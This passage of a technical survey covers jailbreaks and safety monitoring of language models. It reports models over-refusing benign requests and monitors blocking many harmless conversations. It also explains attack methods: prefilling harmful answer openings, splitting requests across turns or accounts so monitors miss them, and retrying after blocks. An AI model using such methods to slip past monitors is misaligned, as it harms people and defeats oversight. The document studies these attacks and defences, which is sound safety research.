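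Stopping also has drawbacks for people with legitimate requests. False alarms are a bigger problem for them than computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated that its input and output classifiers would not significantly raise the cost of running a model on real traffic. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave Claude models toxic and benign biological sequences to screen. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the benign sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%. These refusals may have come from the models' training instead of a separate filter, but they block a legitimate researcher either way.

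Soatto and colleagues account for this in their version of the defender's problem, where the defender tries to make the attacker need as many turns as possible while interfering with ordinary conversations as little as possible. Without a limit on interference, a system could halt every conversation at the first message and count them all as recoverable. So a claim that halting can make a state recoverable should also include the classifier's threshold and how often it fires on harmless conversations.

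### Why certainty is the wrong standard

Suppose someone keeps the strict definitions and calls a state lost only if harm is certain, and safe only if harm is impossible. Hardly any state qualifies for either. A language model gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential. In Jiang and Haghtalab's notation, the probability of token $i$ is

$$P(i\mid b)=\frac{e^{b^\top h_i}}{\sum_j e^{b^\top h_j}}>0$$

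where $b$ is the model's final internal vector for the context and $h_i$ is the vector for the token. An exponential is never zero, so every token has some chance of coming next. Any finite text can therefore follow any context. A refusal can follow the worst jailbreak, and a forged note can follow "good morning".

Some software always picks the most probable token, and some discards the least likely tokens before sampling. A conversation state could be certain to fail or certain to be safe only under those settings.

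Over an unlimited horizon, the opposite problem appears, as it did with the empty kernel. Suppose that each turn carries a 2% chance of failure whatever the defender does. The probability of getting through 50 turns without harm is

$$0.98^{50}\approx 0.36$$

or about 36%, and it keeps falling as the conversation goes on. So over a finite horizon no state is certain to fail, while over an infinite one every state is, including the opening greeting. Neither answer separates a jailbroken conversation from an ordinary one.

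A useful claim therefore has to name a horizon and a probability, as the probabilistic kernel does.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, put numbers of this kind into a definition that researchers can test. They fix a number of turns and ignore outcomes whose probability is below a threshold $p$. If there are $N$ possible outcomes, the number of sampled conversations needed to see every outcome above the threshold with confidence $1-\delta$ is at least

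$$m\ge\max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

With two outcomes, safe and unsafe, and with $p$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, the formula gives 72 conversations. The researcher can use it without knowing how the model works, but the guarantee applies only to the kinds of input that were sampled. If 72 conversations with ordinary users produced no harm, that would be weak evidence that the model is safe against a determined attacker.

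### What text can make a model do

The opening argument holds only if some contexts make harm nearly certain. Three papers from 2023 studied how much text can change a model's behavior and reached different kinds of results.

Soatto and colleagues call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model produce it almost surely within finitely many steps. They define meaningful sentences as those that someone could assemble from text on the internet. They conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable, so an adversary could steer it into any meaningful state.

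The proof depends on the strong assumption that some input leads to each meaning the model could express, and that different meanings come from different inputs. Soatto and colleagues call this assumption "the most fragile element of our analysis" and say that testing it would take experiments too large to be feasible.

Jiang and Haghtalab proved that, for almost all settings of the weights, common transformer designs can produce any internal output from some internal input. But their proof assumes the attacker can directly choose the vectors that represent the input. People who type prompts can choose only from a fixed list of tokens, so the result does not cover ordinary jailbreaks. It also doesn't show that anyone could find the required input in a reasonable time.

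Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, objected that restricting the theory to meaningful sentences excludes the strange inputs people actually use against models. They instead took short passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the most likely to come next. For the token that actually came next in the article, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time. For the 75 tokens the model already thought most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. For tokens picked evenly from the whole ranking, it succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b, one of the three models tested.

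The search sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely by adding four tokens or fewer. A low probability is therefore little assurance that an output will stay unlikely when the context changes. A few well-chosen tokens might also overturn a near-certain harmful answer. But these experiments controlled only one output token, and a refusal or a forged note is much longer.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what added text can do. It applies to self-attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Suppose that $k$ added tokens are meant to steer one such layer towards a desired output. Let $d_i$ be the size of the part of the layer's output at position $i$ that comes from the existing text alone and points away from the target. The target is out of reach if, at any position,

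$$d_i>k\,\gamma_i$$

where $\gamma_i$ depends on the existing text, the weights and the largest permitted size of an added token's vector. Each added token can cancel only so much of the pull of the existing text.

This is close to a point of no return for inserted text. If the pull towards harm is too strong, no insertion of $k$ tokens can produce the desired output. But the limit grows with $k$, so a longer insertion may still work. The theorem also covers only one layer, not a whole model. In both the theorem and the experiments, the added tokens come before the existing text, so the results apply more directly to an operator's opening instructions than to a reminder at turn five.

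Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, explain how a very unlikely behaviour can take over. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part $P_-$, with a small initial weight $\alpha$, and a well-behaved part $P_+$. After the model reads a text $s$, the weight of the bad part becomes

$$w(s)=\frac{\alpha P_-(s)}{\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s)}$$

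Text that is much more typical of the bad part raises its weight. If each such sentence multiplies the odds by about $e^\beta$, the weight climbs very quickly. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt with the following number of sentences brings the model's average behaviour score, on a scale from −1 to 1, to within $\epsilon$ of the bad part's level or below:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

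Experiments on Llama models suggested values of 18 to 30 for $\log(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$. With $\log(1/\alpha)=18$, $\beta=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, five sentences are enough, even though the bad part started with a weight of about one in 66 million.

A defender who can only resample can't keep up with an attacker who can add text. Keeping the best of $n$ answers lengthens the prompt the attacker needs by only $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences, which is less than one sentence for 100 answers and $\beta=5$. Suppose that 10% of answers are still safe. One more sentence multiplies the odds of a bad answer by about 148 and leaves fewer than 0.1% safe, so all 100 draws would be bad about 93% of the time.

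An operator's well-behaved opening prompt lengthens the attack a user needs, in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, refusals also increase the weight of the model's well-behaved component, so the user needs more text in total than in a single prompt.

This proves that an attacker can reach bad behaviour, which is a capture basin result, but not that a conversation becomes unrecoverable. In the formula, the weight of the bad part stays below 1 as long as the good part could also have produced the text, and adding text more typical of the good part would lower it again. This leaves open how much of that text a defender would need and whether it would fit before the next harmful answer.

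Besides a positive probability, the theorem also needs assumptions about how the model's distribution splits. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but Wolf and colleagues assume that the parts stay clearly distinguishable as the text gets longer and that no prompt makes the bad part behave well. They could not extract the two parts from a real model, so they used a fine-tuned copy to stand in for the bad one. They tested attitudes such as agreeableness, while the theorem is about the next sentence. A model might adopt a hostile tone within five sentences and still be unable to write dangerous instructions that it never learned.

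Later experiments cast doubt on universal claims about control. Cheng and colleagues say that earlier theories of generative models often rely on impractical assumptions. They asked three small models to write stories at a chosen level of formality and gave feedback after each attempt. None of the models could reach every level within five turns without examples in the first message. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Control depended on the model, the task and the starting text. These were harmless tasks with scripted feedback, so an attacker who adapts might do better. Similarly, a defender's reminder that rescues one model may not help another.

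### What counts as the state

A claim that a state is lost also depends on what the researcher counts as the state. The usual choices differ in how much of the conversation they keep:

| State | Does it fix the probabilities of what comes next? | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Yes, for given weights and settings | The effects of any earlier steering |
| Cached activations | Yes, for given weights and settings | Nothing needed for the next token |
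| One layer's activations for the latest token | Only approximately | Most of the information stored for earlier tokens |
| Sentence embeddings | Only roughly | Exact wording and often who wrote what |

The full text of the conversation is the simplest choice, and the one Bhargava and colleagues use. But it grows with every token, and two conversations almost never have the same text. A researcher who finds that one text is past the point of no return therefore learns little about others without a way to tell which texts are similar.

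Cached activations are numbers that a transformer stores for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Karnik and Bansal treat them as an exact state. Once steering is allowed, the state needs to include them, because two conversations with identical text can have different caches and continue differently if the software keeps the steered values. However, the cache grows with the conversation, and outsiders cannot read it.

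Karnik and Bansal keep only one layer's activations for the latest token, which gives them a state of fixed size. They also assume the model always picks its most probable next token. These simplifications make the mathematics manageable, but later layers still use what the model stored for earlier tokens, so two conversations could have the same activations at that layer and then diverge.

A sentence embedding compresses further, representing the meaning of a whole message as a list of numbers. Paraphrases end up close together, which helps when comparing conversations, but small differences in wording can matter a great deal. In the experiments by Bhargava and colleagues, four tokens were sometimes enough to change the most likely next token.

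With a compressed state, a probability of recovery can mean two things. Suppose reminders work 90% of the time in conversations with a certain embedding. Each conversation might have a 90% chance of recovery. Or reminders might always work in nine conversations out of ten and never in the tenth, which would already be past its point of no return for reminders. Distinguishing these cases requires running each conversation repeatedly from its full state.

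## Harm that no later refusal can undo

A model can recover after the harm is done, for example by refusing again once the employee has saved the forged note. In another conversation, reminders may no longer affect the model at turn five, even though no harm has happened and none will if a classifier withholds the note. A researcher who checks only whether the model went back to refusing would count the first conversation as a recovery and the second as a loss.

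Information is the clearest case of something nobody can take back once it is released. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines the term as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. In biology, *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that one well-meaning scientist can release such a hazard "irretrievably". Late attempts at secrecy can make things worse. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that a public dispute over a publication also draws attention to its contents and shows bad actors which approaches worry the experts.

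Whether harm can still be prevented after a model discloses something depends on who can act. If the model reveals a password, nobody can make the user forget it, but the account's owner can replace it with a new one. If the model reveals a method for making a poison, nobody can make the method stop working. Anyone who claims that harm can no longer be prevented therefore needs to list the interventions available both inside and outside the conversation.

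Products also differ in when text reaches the user. By default, Amazon's Bedrock service holds back pieces of an answer until its filters have checked them, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). In 2023, Microsoft offered approved customers a mode in which the filters run while the answer is being sent, and warned that some harmful text might reach users before the filters react.

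### The turn that gives the user enough

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, try to locate the answer that completes what an attacker needs. Let $h_{t-1}$ be the conversation so far, $q_t$ the user's new message and $\tilde r_t$ the candidate answer, which the model has written but the user has not yet seen. For a harmful goal $g$, the harm-enabling turn is

$$t^*=\min\{t:\ \mathrm{Suff}(h_{t-1},q_t,\tilde r_t;\,g)=1\}$$

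$\mathrm{Suff}$ equals 1 if the information in the conversation, including the candidate answer, is enough for a capable person to achieve $g$, and 0 otherwise. If no turn qualifies, $t^*$ is infinite.

The test has to include the candidate answer because the same question can lead to very different disclosures. Suppose the employee asks how clinics usually word their sick notes. The model might reply that wording varies, or it might supply three complete paragraphs of sample wording. A monitor that reads only the user's messages can't distinguish the two replies, so it either blocks the harmless one or allows the harmful one.

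The earlier answers matter because the last piece may be innocuous. Three paragraphs about a sprained ankle are useless to a forger without a letterhead, but if the model drafted a letterhead at turn two, the paragraphs complete the forgery. Harm within an answer is usually dated differently. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), human annotators marked the explicitly risky tokens in 300 answers, and the first such token counted as the onset of risk. That works for an answer that is harmful by itself, but a harm-enabling answer might not contain any token that an annotator would mark.

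At $t^*$ the defender can still prevent the harm by withholding the candidate answer. The point of no return for withholding comes immediately afterwards, when the user receives the answer. Blocking at an earlier turn would also prevent this harm but would deny the user information that was not yet enough to hurt anyone, and most people who ask such questions presumably have no harmful goal.

### Labelling and training

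To train a monitor, Shen and colleagues needed conversations with a known $t^*$. They took 400 harmful and 400 benign requests, split evenly between chemistry and cybersecurity, from an existing collection. An automated attacker pursued each harmful request by asking GPT-5.2 a series of questions that each looked harmless on its own. The attacker could try several questions at each step, and after a refusal it could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.

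After every answer, an automated judge decided whether the conversation contained enough information to achieve the goal. The first "yes" ended the conversation, and that turn became the label. The same program gathered information for the benign requests, which share much of the technical vocabulary. For those, the team set $t^*$ to infinity. Running 20 conversations per request produced 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign conversations.

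A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked that each marked turn was sufficient and that the turn before it was not. Because delivered information only accumulates, checking one turn back should be enough if the judge is consistent. But both judges were language models, so the labels reflect their assessments of what a capable person could do with the text. Shen and colleagues describe the labels as empirical estimates that could change with the judge or the attacker's prior knowledge.

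The monitor, TurnGate, is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights. It reads the conversation and the candidate answer and produces one token, meaning pass or block. In the first stage of training it learned to imitate the correct decision at each turn, with more weight on the decisions where a mistake would cost more. The second stage used reinforcement learning on the recorded conversations, with this reward:

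$$R_t=\begin{cases}u_{\text{ben}}\,\mathbf 1[t<t^*]-c_{\text{miss}}\,\mathbf 1[t=t^*] & \text{if it passes}\\[4pt] u_{\text{hit}}\,\mathbf 1[t=t^*]-c_{\text{early}}(1-\phi)\,\mathbf 1[t<t^*<\infty]-c_{\text{fp}}\,\mathbf 1[t^*=\infty] & \text{if it blocks}\end{cases}$$

Each $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The monitor gains by passing safe turns and blocking exactly at the harm-enabling turn $t^*$. It loses by letting $t^*$ through, blocking too soon or blocking a benign conversation. The term $\phi$ reduces the penalty for near misses. With $\phi=t/t^*$, the penalty for blocking at turn two is half of $c_{\text{early}}$ when $t^*=4$.

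### How often TurnGate blocks in time

The test used conversations that grew from requests the monitor had not seen:

| Monitor | Benign conversations passed | Harmful: blocked at $t^*$ | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| TurnGate after the first stage only | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| Same small model, trained on whole-conversation labels | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
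| GPT-5.2 with a prompt, reading everything | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt, reading only the user's messages | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

TurnGate stopped about 82% of the harmful conversations in time, though it blocked half of those earlier than necessary. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, let nearly everything through.

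The table is limited evidence that reading the model's answers helps. GPT-5.2 missed fewer attacks when it saw only the user's messages, but it raised many more false alarms. The two versions also used different prompts, one asking about the intention behind the whole series of messages and the other asking whether the exchange produces harmful content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answers. Training TurnGate without the answers would be a better test. The case for reading the answers rests mainly on the logic of the definition, which seems sound.

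TurnGate's false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. It blocked 16.6% of the benign conversations. If one in every 1,000 conversations like these were harmful, it would block about 166 benign ones for each harmful one it might catch. The benign conversations were designed to resemble attacks, so TurnGate should block a smaller share of ordinary traffic. One benign conversation was about the sociology of drug trafficking. TurnGate allowed all three turns, while three other monitors blocked the conversation, each at a different turn.

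A persistent attacker also gets through much more often. When Shen and colleagues let the automated attacker react to TurnGate's blocks, in rounds of five attempts, it succeeded on 26% of the harmful requests within one round and on nearly 68% within five rounds. Blocking one answer at the right moment is therefore not enough if the user can go back and ask differently.

The monitor also transferred only partly between subjects. It missed 20.8% of attacks in cybersecurity conversations when it had trained on that subject, and 50.3% when it had trained only on chemistry. Its miss rate on chemistry rose from 11.8% to 41.2% when it had trained only on cybersecurity. Much of what TurnGate has learned about how information adds up seems to be specific to the field.

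### Information available elsewhere

Taken literally, $\mathrm{Suff}$ depends only on the conversation. If a chatbot repeats, over four turns, information found in any library, the fourth turn counts as harm-enabling even though the user could already have found it there. Lewis and colleagues suggest instead that high-risk information should add significantly to the capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available.

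The definition can absorb this if it includes the user's background knowledge. Let $B$ be everything the user already knows or could easily look up, and let $D_t$ be everything the model will have delivered by the end of turn $t$. Then

$$t^*_B=\min\{t:\ \mathrm{Suff}(B\cup D_t;\,g)=1\}\quad\text{provided that}\quad \mathrm{Suff}(B;\,g)=0$$

As $B$ grows, the harm-enabling turn comes earlier, because the user needs less from the model. Once $B$ is sufficient by itself, there is no such turn. In two conversations with identical text, a well-read attacker can therefore reach the harm-enabling turn at turn two, while a novice could continue safely until turn six.

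This fits what Lewis and colleagues say about the pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when more of the others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. They also note that sophisticated actors would probably rediscover an easy piece unaided, while unsophisticated ones might never find it. An operator who doesn't know which kind of user they are dealing with has to assume some $B$. Assuming a large $B$ protects against experts who lack one piece, but it blocks everyone else earlier.

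"Available elsewhere" also covers a wide range. A fact may be public but scattered over forty papers in two languages, and a model that finds, selects and explains the relevant parts has still helped the user. Bostrom's typology includes the attention hazard, which *types of information hazards* describes as the added risk from drawing attention to potent ideas even when they are already "known". So public availability lowers the harm a model can add, but not necessarily to zero. A yes-or-no $\mathrm{Suff}$ cannot express that. The change in the user's probability of success due to the model's help would be closer to what people care about, though much harder to estimate.

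### Requests spread over separate accounts

Suppose the employee gets the letterhead from one account, the medical wording from a second and a plausible clinic address from a third. In each conversation, $t^*$ is infinite. A monitor that checks each conversation separately would be right, by its own definition, to pass every answer, but the employee would still have a forged note.

Information accumulates with the person, so tracking it by conversation is a mistake. If $D_t$ included everything the same person had received from any account, the harm-enabling turn would exist again as whichever of the three answers arrived last. That might be the clinic address, the most harmless-looking of the three.

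This repairs the definition but doesn't give the defender a way to apply it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, classifies attacks by where the harmful intent is located and argues that this location determines how much of an interaction a monitor must observe. For the three accounts, the monitor would have to know that they belong to one person. A provider might sometimes work that out, but doing so would reduce its users' privacy. If the employee had used three competing chatbots, no provider could work it out unless the companies shared their records.

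The full text of a conversation determines the probabilities of the model's next words, but it isn't always enough to tell whether the harm is still preventable. That can also depend on what the user has from other sources, which nobody can restore to an earlier state or rerun.

### When refusing causes the harm

A chatbot can normally withhold an answer safely, although people with legitimate questions then go without help. This stops being true once a model acts in the world. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle and declines to produce a steering command, the car hits the obstacle. A moving car has no equivalent of the permanently safe state that the stop action led to in the five-state example.

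Pandya and colleagues build their framework around this problem. They define the failure set $\mathcal F$ over states of the world, such as collisions or an empty bank account. The agent cannot see the world directly, so it works from an internal state $z$, an encoding of its recent observations and actions. A function $\mathcal D$ translates $z$ back into a state of the world. The maximal latent safe set is

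$$\Omega^*=\{z_0:\ \text{some policy keeps } \mathcal D(z_\tau)\notin\mathcal F \text{ for every } \tau\ge 0\}$$

This is the agent's viability kernel, defined over internal states. An internal state compatible with several states of the world is safe only if all of them lie outside $\mathcal F$. An agent can therefore have a smaller safe set than a better-informed agent in the same position.

Their guardrail, ReGuard, has a monitor and a fallback policy. The monitor estimates the safety value function for each action the agent proposes. If the value is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy replaces it with the action it rates safest. Both come from a single fine-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters, trained on the results of simulated actions rather than on labelled text. The guardrail needs only the proposed actions, so it can work with different agents.

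### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the first simulation, the agent steers a car past two obstacles at constant speed. It reads a description of its position and picks left, right or straight on.

| Who chose the steering | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's verdict on each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
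| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general-purpose models had no special training for the task, and these results are from 2025, so newer models may well steer better. The result about timing is more lasting. Pandya and colleagues trained a version of Llama Guard to predict whether the agent's next action would cause a crash, and to stop the agent if so. The guarded agent had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash. It succeeded no more often than the unguarded agent.

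They then gave this monitor a recovery policy that reached the goal 81.9% of the time when driving from the start, but success still didn't improve substantially. By the time a crash was one step away, even a good driver often couldn't have avoided it.

ReGuard's monitor detected only 56% of the cases in which its fallback policy would have failed to save the car. It tends to overestimate the chance of recovery, which is the dangerous direction of error for anyone using such a monitor to decide whether a point of no return has passed.

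The second simulation gives the agent an overfull online shopping cart and a $50 budget. The agent can remove at most five items before checkout. If it refuses to act, the purchase goes through. ReGuard and GPT-4o both met the budget for seven of the eight starting carts, while the untrained Llama models did so for four or five. Eight carts are too few to distinguish these models with confidence.

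A smaller invented cart shows how the shop can have a point of no return. It holds items at $40, $30, $25 and $20, and the agent has two removals left. Removing the two most expensive items leaves $45, which is within budget. Suppose the agent removes the $20 item first. The total falls from $115 to $95, which looks like progress, but with one removal left, even removing the $40 item leaves $55, which is over budget. The first removal made overspending unavoidable before the agent had paid anything.

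In the third simulation, ReGuard only gave advice, and a second language model played the driver. The experimenters supplied the correct direction, so the simulation tested whether ReGuard could word the advice persuasively. One version of the driver did the opposite of what it heard unless the advice sounded urgent. When ReGuard stepped in only at moments of danger, the ordinary driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and the contrary driver's from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard still intervened often, at 62% of steps with the ordinary driver and 72% with the contrary one.

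A sentence as harmless as "steer left" can cause a collision, depending on where the car is and how the driver responds to advice.

### Failure as an outcome

The failure set should therefore contain outcomes, such as "the employee has enough to forge the note" or "the purchase exceeds the budget". A failure set made of alarming sentences wrongly includes the discussion of drug trafficking and omits the clinic address.

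Defining failure by outcomes also moves the last safe moment. If the employee can find the clinic address with a search engine, withholding it at turn five achieves nothing, and the last chance for a useful refusal was at turn four, when the employee asked for the medical wording. The visibly forged note might not appear until turn six, or might never appear if the employee assembles it at home. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) offers one way to look for these earlier moments. It uses a language model to pick out the turns in a failed conversation whose information the final answer reused or combined, ignoring turns that merely look risky.

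A defender could intervene very early. *HRGuard* (2026), a safeguard against one agent manipulating another through their relationship, mostly intervenes at turn two. But in its main experiments, the safeguard was told which speaker was the attacker. Without that information, blocking early requires guessing what the user wants. Identifying the harm-enabling turn is useful because it lets the defender wait for more evidence before intervening.

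Outcomes are harder to observe than sentences, however. Pandya and colleagues could train on outcomes because a simulator recorded every collision and overspent budget, and they list the need for such simulators as a limitation. No one has a simulator for what a user will do with an answer after the conversation ends. For conversations, $\mathrm{Suff}$ is used instead. It indicates whether the user could now cause harm, which is easier to judge than whether they will.

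## Refusal after a harmful answer has begun

A model that has already written the letterhead and first line of a forged clinic note might finish the note or stop and refuse. Researchers have used prefills of different lengths to test which is more likely and to look for a point after which the model no longer refuses.

### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

For many models, the point of no return comes almost as soon as the answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. Given 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama-2-7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but that share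 fell to 2.1% when the team started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can make a model look safe by changing little more than its opening words.

To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, they collected harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 and compared chat models with their base models at each token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

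$$D_k=\sum_{v}P_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before token $k$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. $D_k$ is zero when both models give every token the same probability. For both Llama and Google's open Gemma models, $D_k$ was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

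A model can refuse a harmful request and still complete the harmful answer once it has begun, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If training pushes the probability of the first token to zero, the model never gives that answer when asked, even if the rest would follow with certainty. When a prefill supplies the first token, the probability of completing the answer depends only on the remaining tokens.

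Without a prefill, Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never complied with the harmful instructions. When its response was prefilled with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. The rate rose to 51.5% at 10 tokens, 56.1% at 20 and 57.0% at 40. Most of the increase therefore came from the first five tokens, and going from 20 to 40 added less than one percentage point. Even at 40 tokens, GPT-4, which acted as the judge, classed 43% of the continuations as not harmful.

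Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pattern. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that start to comply and then refuse, because it would sound unnatural. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once its answers to harmful requests nearly always open with a refusal, training rarely penalizes what it would write after a harmful opening.

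### Training models to turn back

Ordinary refusal training lacks examples of refusals that start partway through a harmful answer, so Qi and colleagues added them. They trained the model to increase $P(r\mid x,h_{\le k})$, where $x$ is a request, $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and $r$ is a refusal. They set $k$ to zero half the time, as in ordinary refusal training, and otherwise drew it at random from 1 to 100. When $k$ is above zero, the text reads strangely because it breaks off in the middle of a harmful sentence to apologise. Training on 256 such examples, mixed with harmless ones, cut the success rate of 40-token prefill attacks from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

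*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, from the same year, takes this further. Each of Qi's examples contains only one switch from harm to refusal. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) adds a second term to the training loss, which rewards the model for giving a high probability to the word "sorry" at every position of the harmful answer $\hat r$:

$$\mathcal L=-\log P(r\mid q,\hat r_{<k})-\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat r|}\log P(\text{sorry}\mid q,\hat r_{<t})$$

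Here $q$ is the harmful question and $r$ is a safe answer. Across six kinds of attack on Llama-3-70B, the average success rate was 70.6% with standard safety training and 8.8% with this method. One of those attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time after training in Qi's style and 4.0% of the time with the extra term. Another attack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, still succeeded 21.5% of the time.

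These methods leave the harmful beginning in the answer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, instead trained models to withdraw it. When an answer starts badly, the model can write a special reset token and begin again. The software removes everything before that token from the final answer, but the removed text stays in the model's context, which may help it write a safer answer.

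With resets, the share of unsafe answers fell from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma-2-2B. The Llama model reset 49.9% of its answers to the safety tests. Since a similar model without resets gave unsafe answers only about 5% of the time, many of those resets were presumably false alarms. Resets delayed the first useful word by about a second on average, but almost none occurred on ordinary tasks.

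A reset works only if the software withholds the answer until the model has had a chance to reset. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can still read the deleted text. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) describes a more precise version, in which the model outputs the type of violation and then goes back a chosen number of tokens, so it can keep the harmless part of the answer.

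*Course-Correction* (2024) introduced a benchmark for how well models turn back after starting a harmful answer, found that ten popular models varied in this ability, and offered 750,000 pairs of answers for training models to turn back promptly. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) trains models to refuse after a partly harmful answer and uses unlearning to directly lower the probability of the harmful continuation.

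### Why later tokens change less

Missing examples may not be the only cause. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that the training signal itself weakens as an answer goes on. They measure the signal from token $t$ by the size of the gradient

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right\rVert_2$$

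where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A large gradient means that training on this token changes the weights a lot. On their account, early tokens produce large gradients because they depend on less text and influence everything after them. Later tokens produce small ones, so safety training ends before it has finished changing how the model behaves there.

Bach and colleagues find the unfinished parts by looking for tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is writing, they penalise each of these tokens in proportion to the gap between the two models' scores for it. This reduced the success rate of 4-token prefills from 47.5% to 0.2% and changed most scores on ordinary benchmarks by no more than a point or two. The method needs both models in memory at once, so they also built the penalty into training, where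 it cut attack success by 48–98%.

The experiment is good evidence that exaggerating the difference between a safety-trained model and its base makes harmful continuations rarer, but it's weaker evidence for the explanation. Probabilities sum to 1, so training that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely. Even after perfectly successful training, some tokens will therefore be more likely under the base model than under the trained one.

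Qi's results also fit this account poorly. Many of the 256 training examples placed the refusal dozens of tokens into an answer, and the model learned from them with an ordinary training loss. If gradients at those positions were too weak for the model to learn from, the attack success rate should not have dropped from 57.0% to 4.5%. A lack of suitable examples seems to explain more of shallow alignment than weak gradients do, although both could contribute.

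### Any-Depth Alignment

These results all concern fairly short prefills. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. Well-behaved models rarely write harmful answers that long, so the team generated them with a GPT model they had fine-tuned to comply. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They gave the first $d$ tokens of such an answer to another model and searched the next 50 tokens that model wrote for phrases typical of a refusal.

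A 25-token prefill reduced refusal rates on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from about 100% to below 10%, even for gpt-oss, OpenAI's model with public weights. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers describe as strongly aligned at depth, refused less than 25% of the time with a 100-token prefill.

They then tried inserting the assistant header, the marker that opens the model's turn, in the middle of the answer. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the conversation, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software sends the refusal to the user and ends the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original answer continues.

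Outsiders cannot insert the header directly with Claude Sonnet 4, so the team added a very short assistant message after the prefill. The refusal rate rose to over 95% with 500 harmful tokens prefilled, and it stayed at 90% or more on all four sets of requests with up to 2,500 harmful tokens.

Shallow alignment may explain why this works. Safety training teaches the model to refuse just after an assistant header. Inserting a new header after token 500 of a harmful answer makes the next token the first of a new turn, where the model has learned to refuse. The intervention doesn't need to train the model to refuse later in an answer.

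The second version of the method reads the model's activations instead of waiting for it to write. After inserting the header, the software takes the vector of activations $a$ at one of the header's tokens, in one middle layer, and computes

$$P(\text{harmful})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top a+b)}}$$

A linear probe is a very simple classifier that learns its weights $w$ and offset $b$ from labelled examples. If the probe's score is high enough, the software stops the answer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained the probe on 600,000 examples from the first 500 tokens of harmful and harmless answers. It was more than 99.5% accurate on held-out examples, and it still caught nearly 100% of harmful prefills at 2,500 tokens, five times the greatest depth in its training data. Probes that read the latest token of the answer, with no header inserted, did consistently worse.

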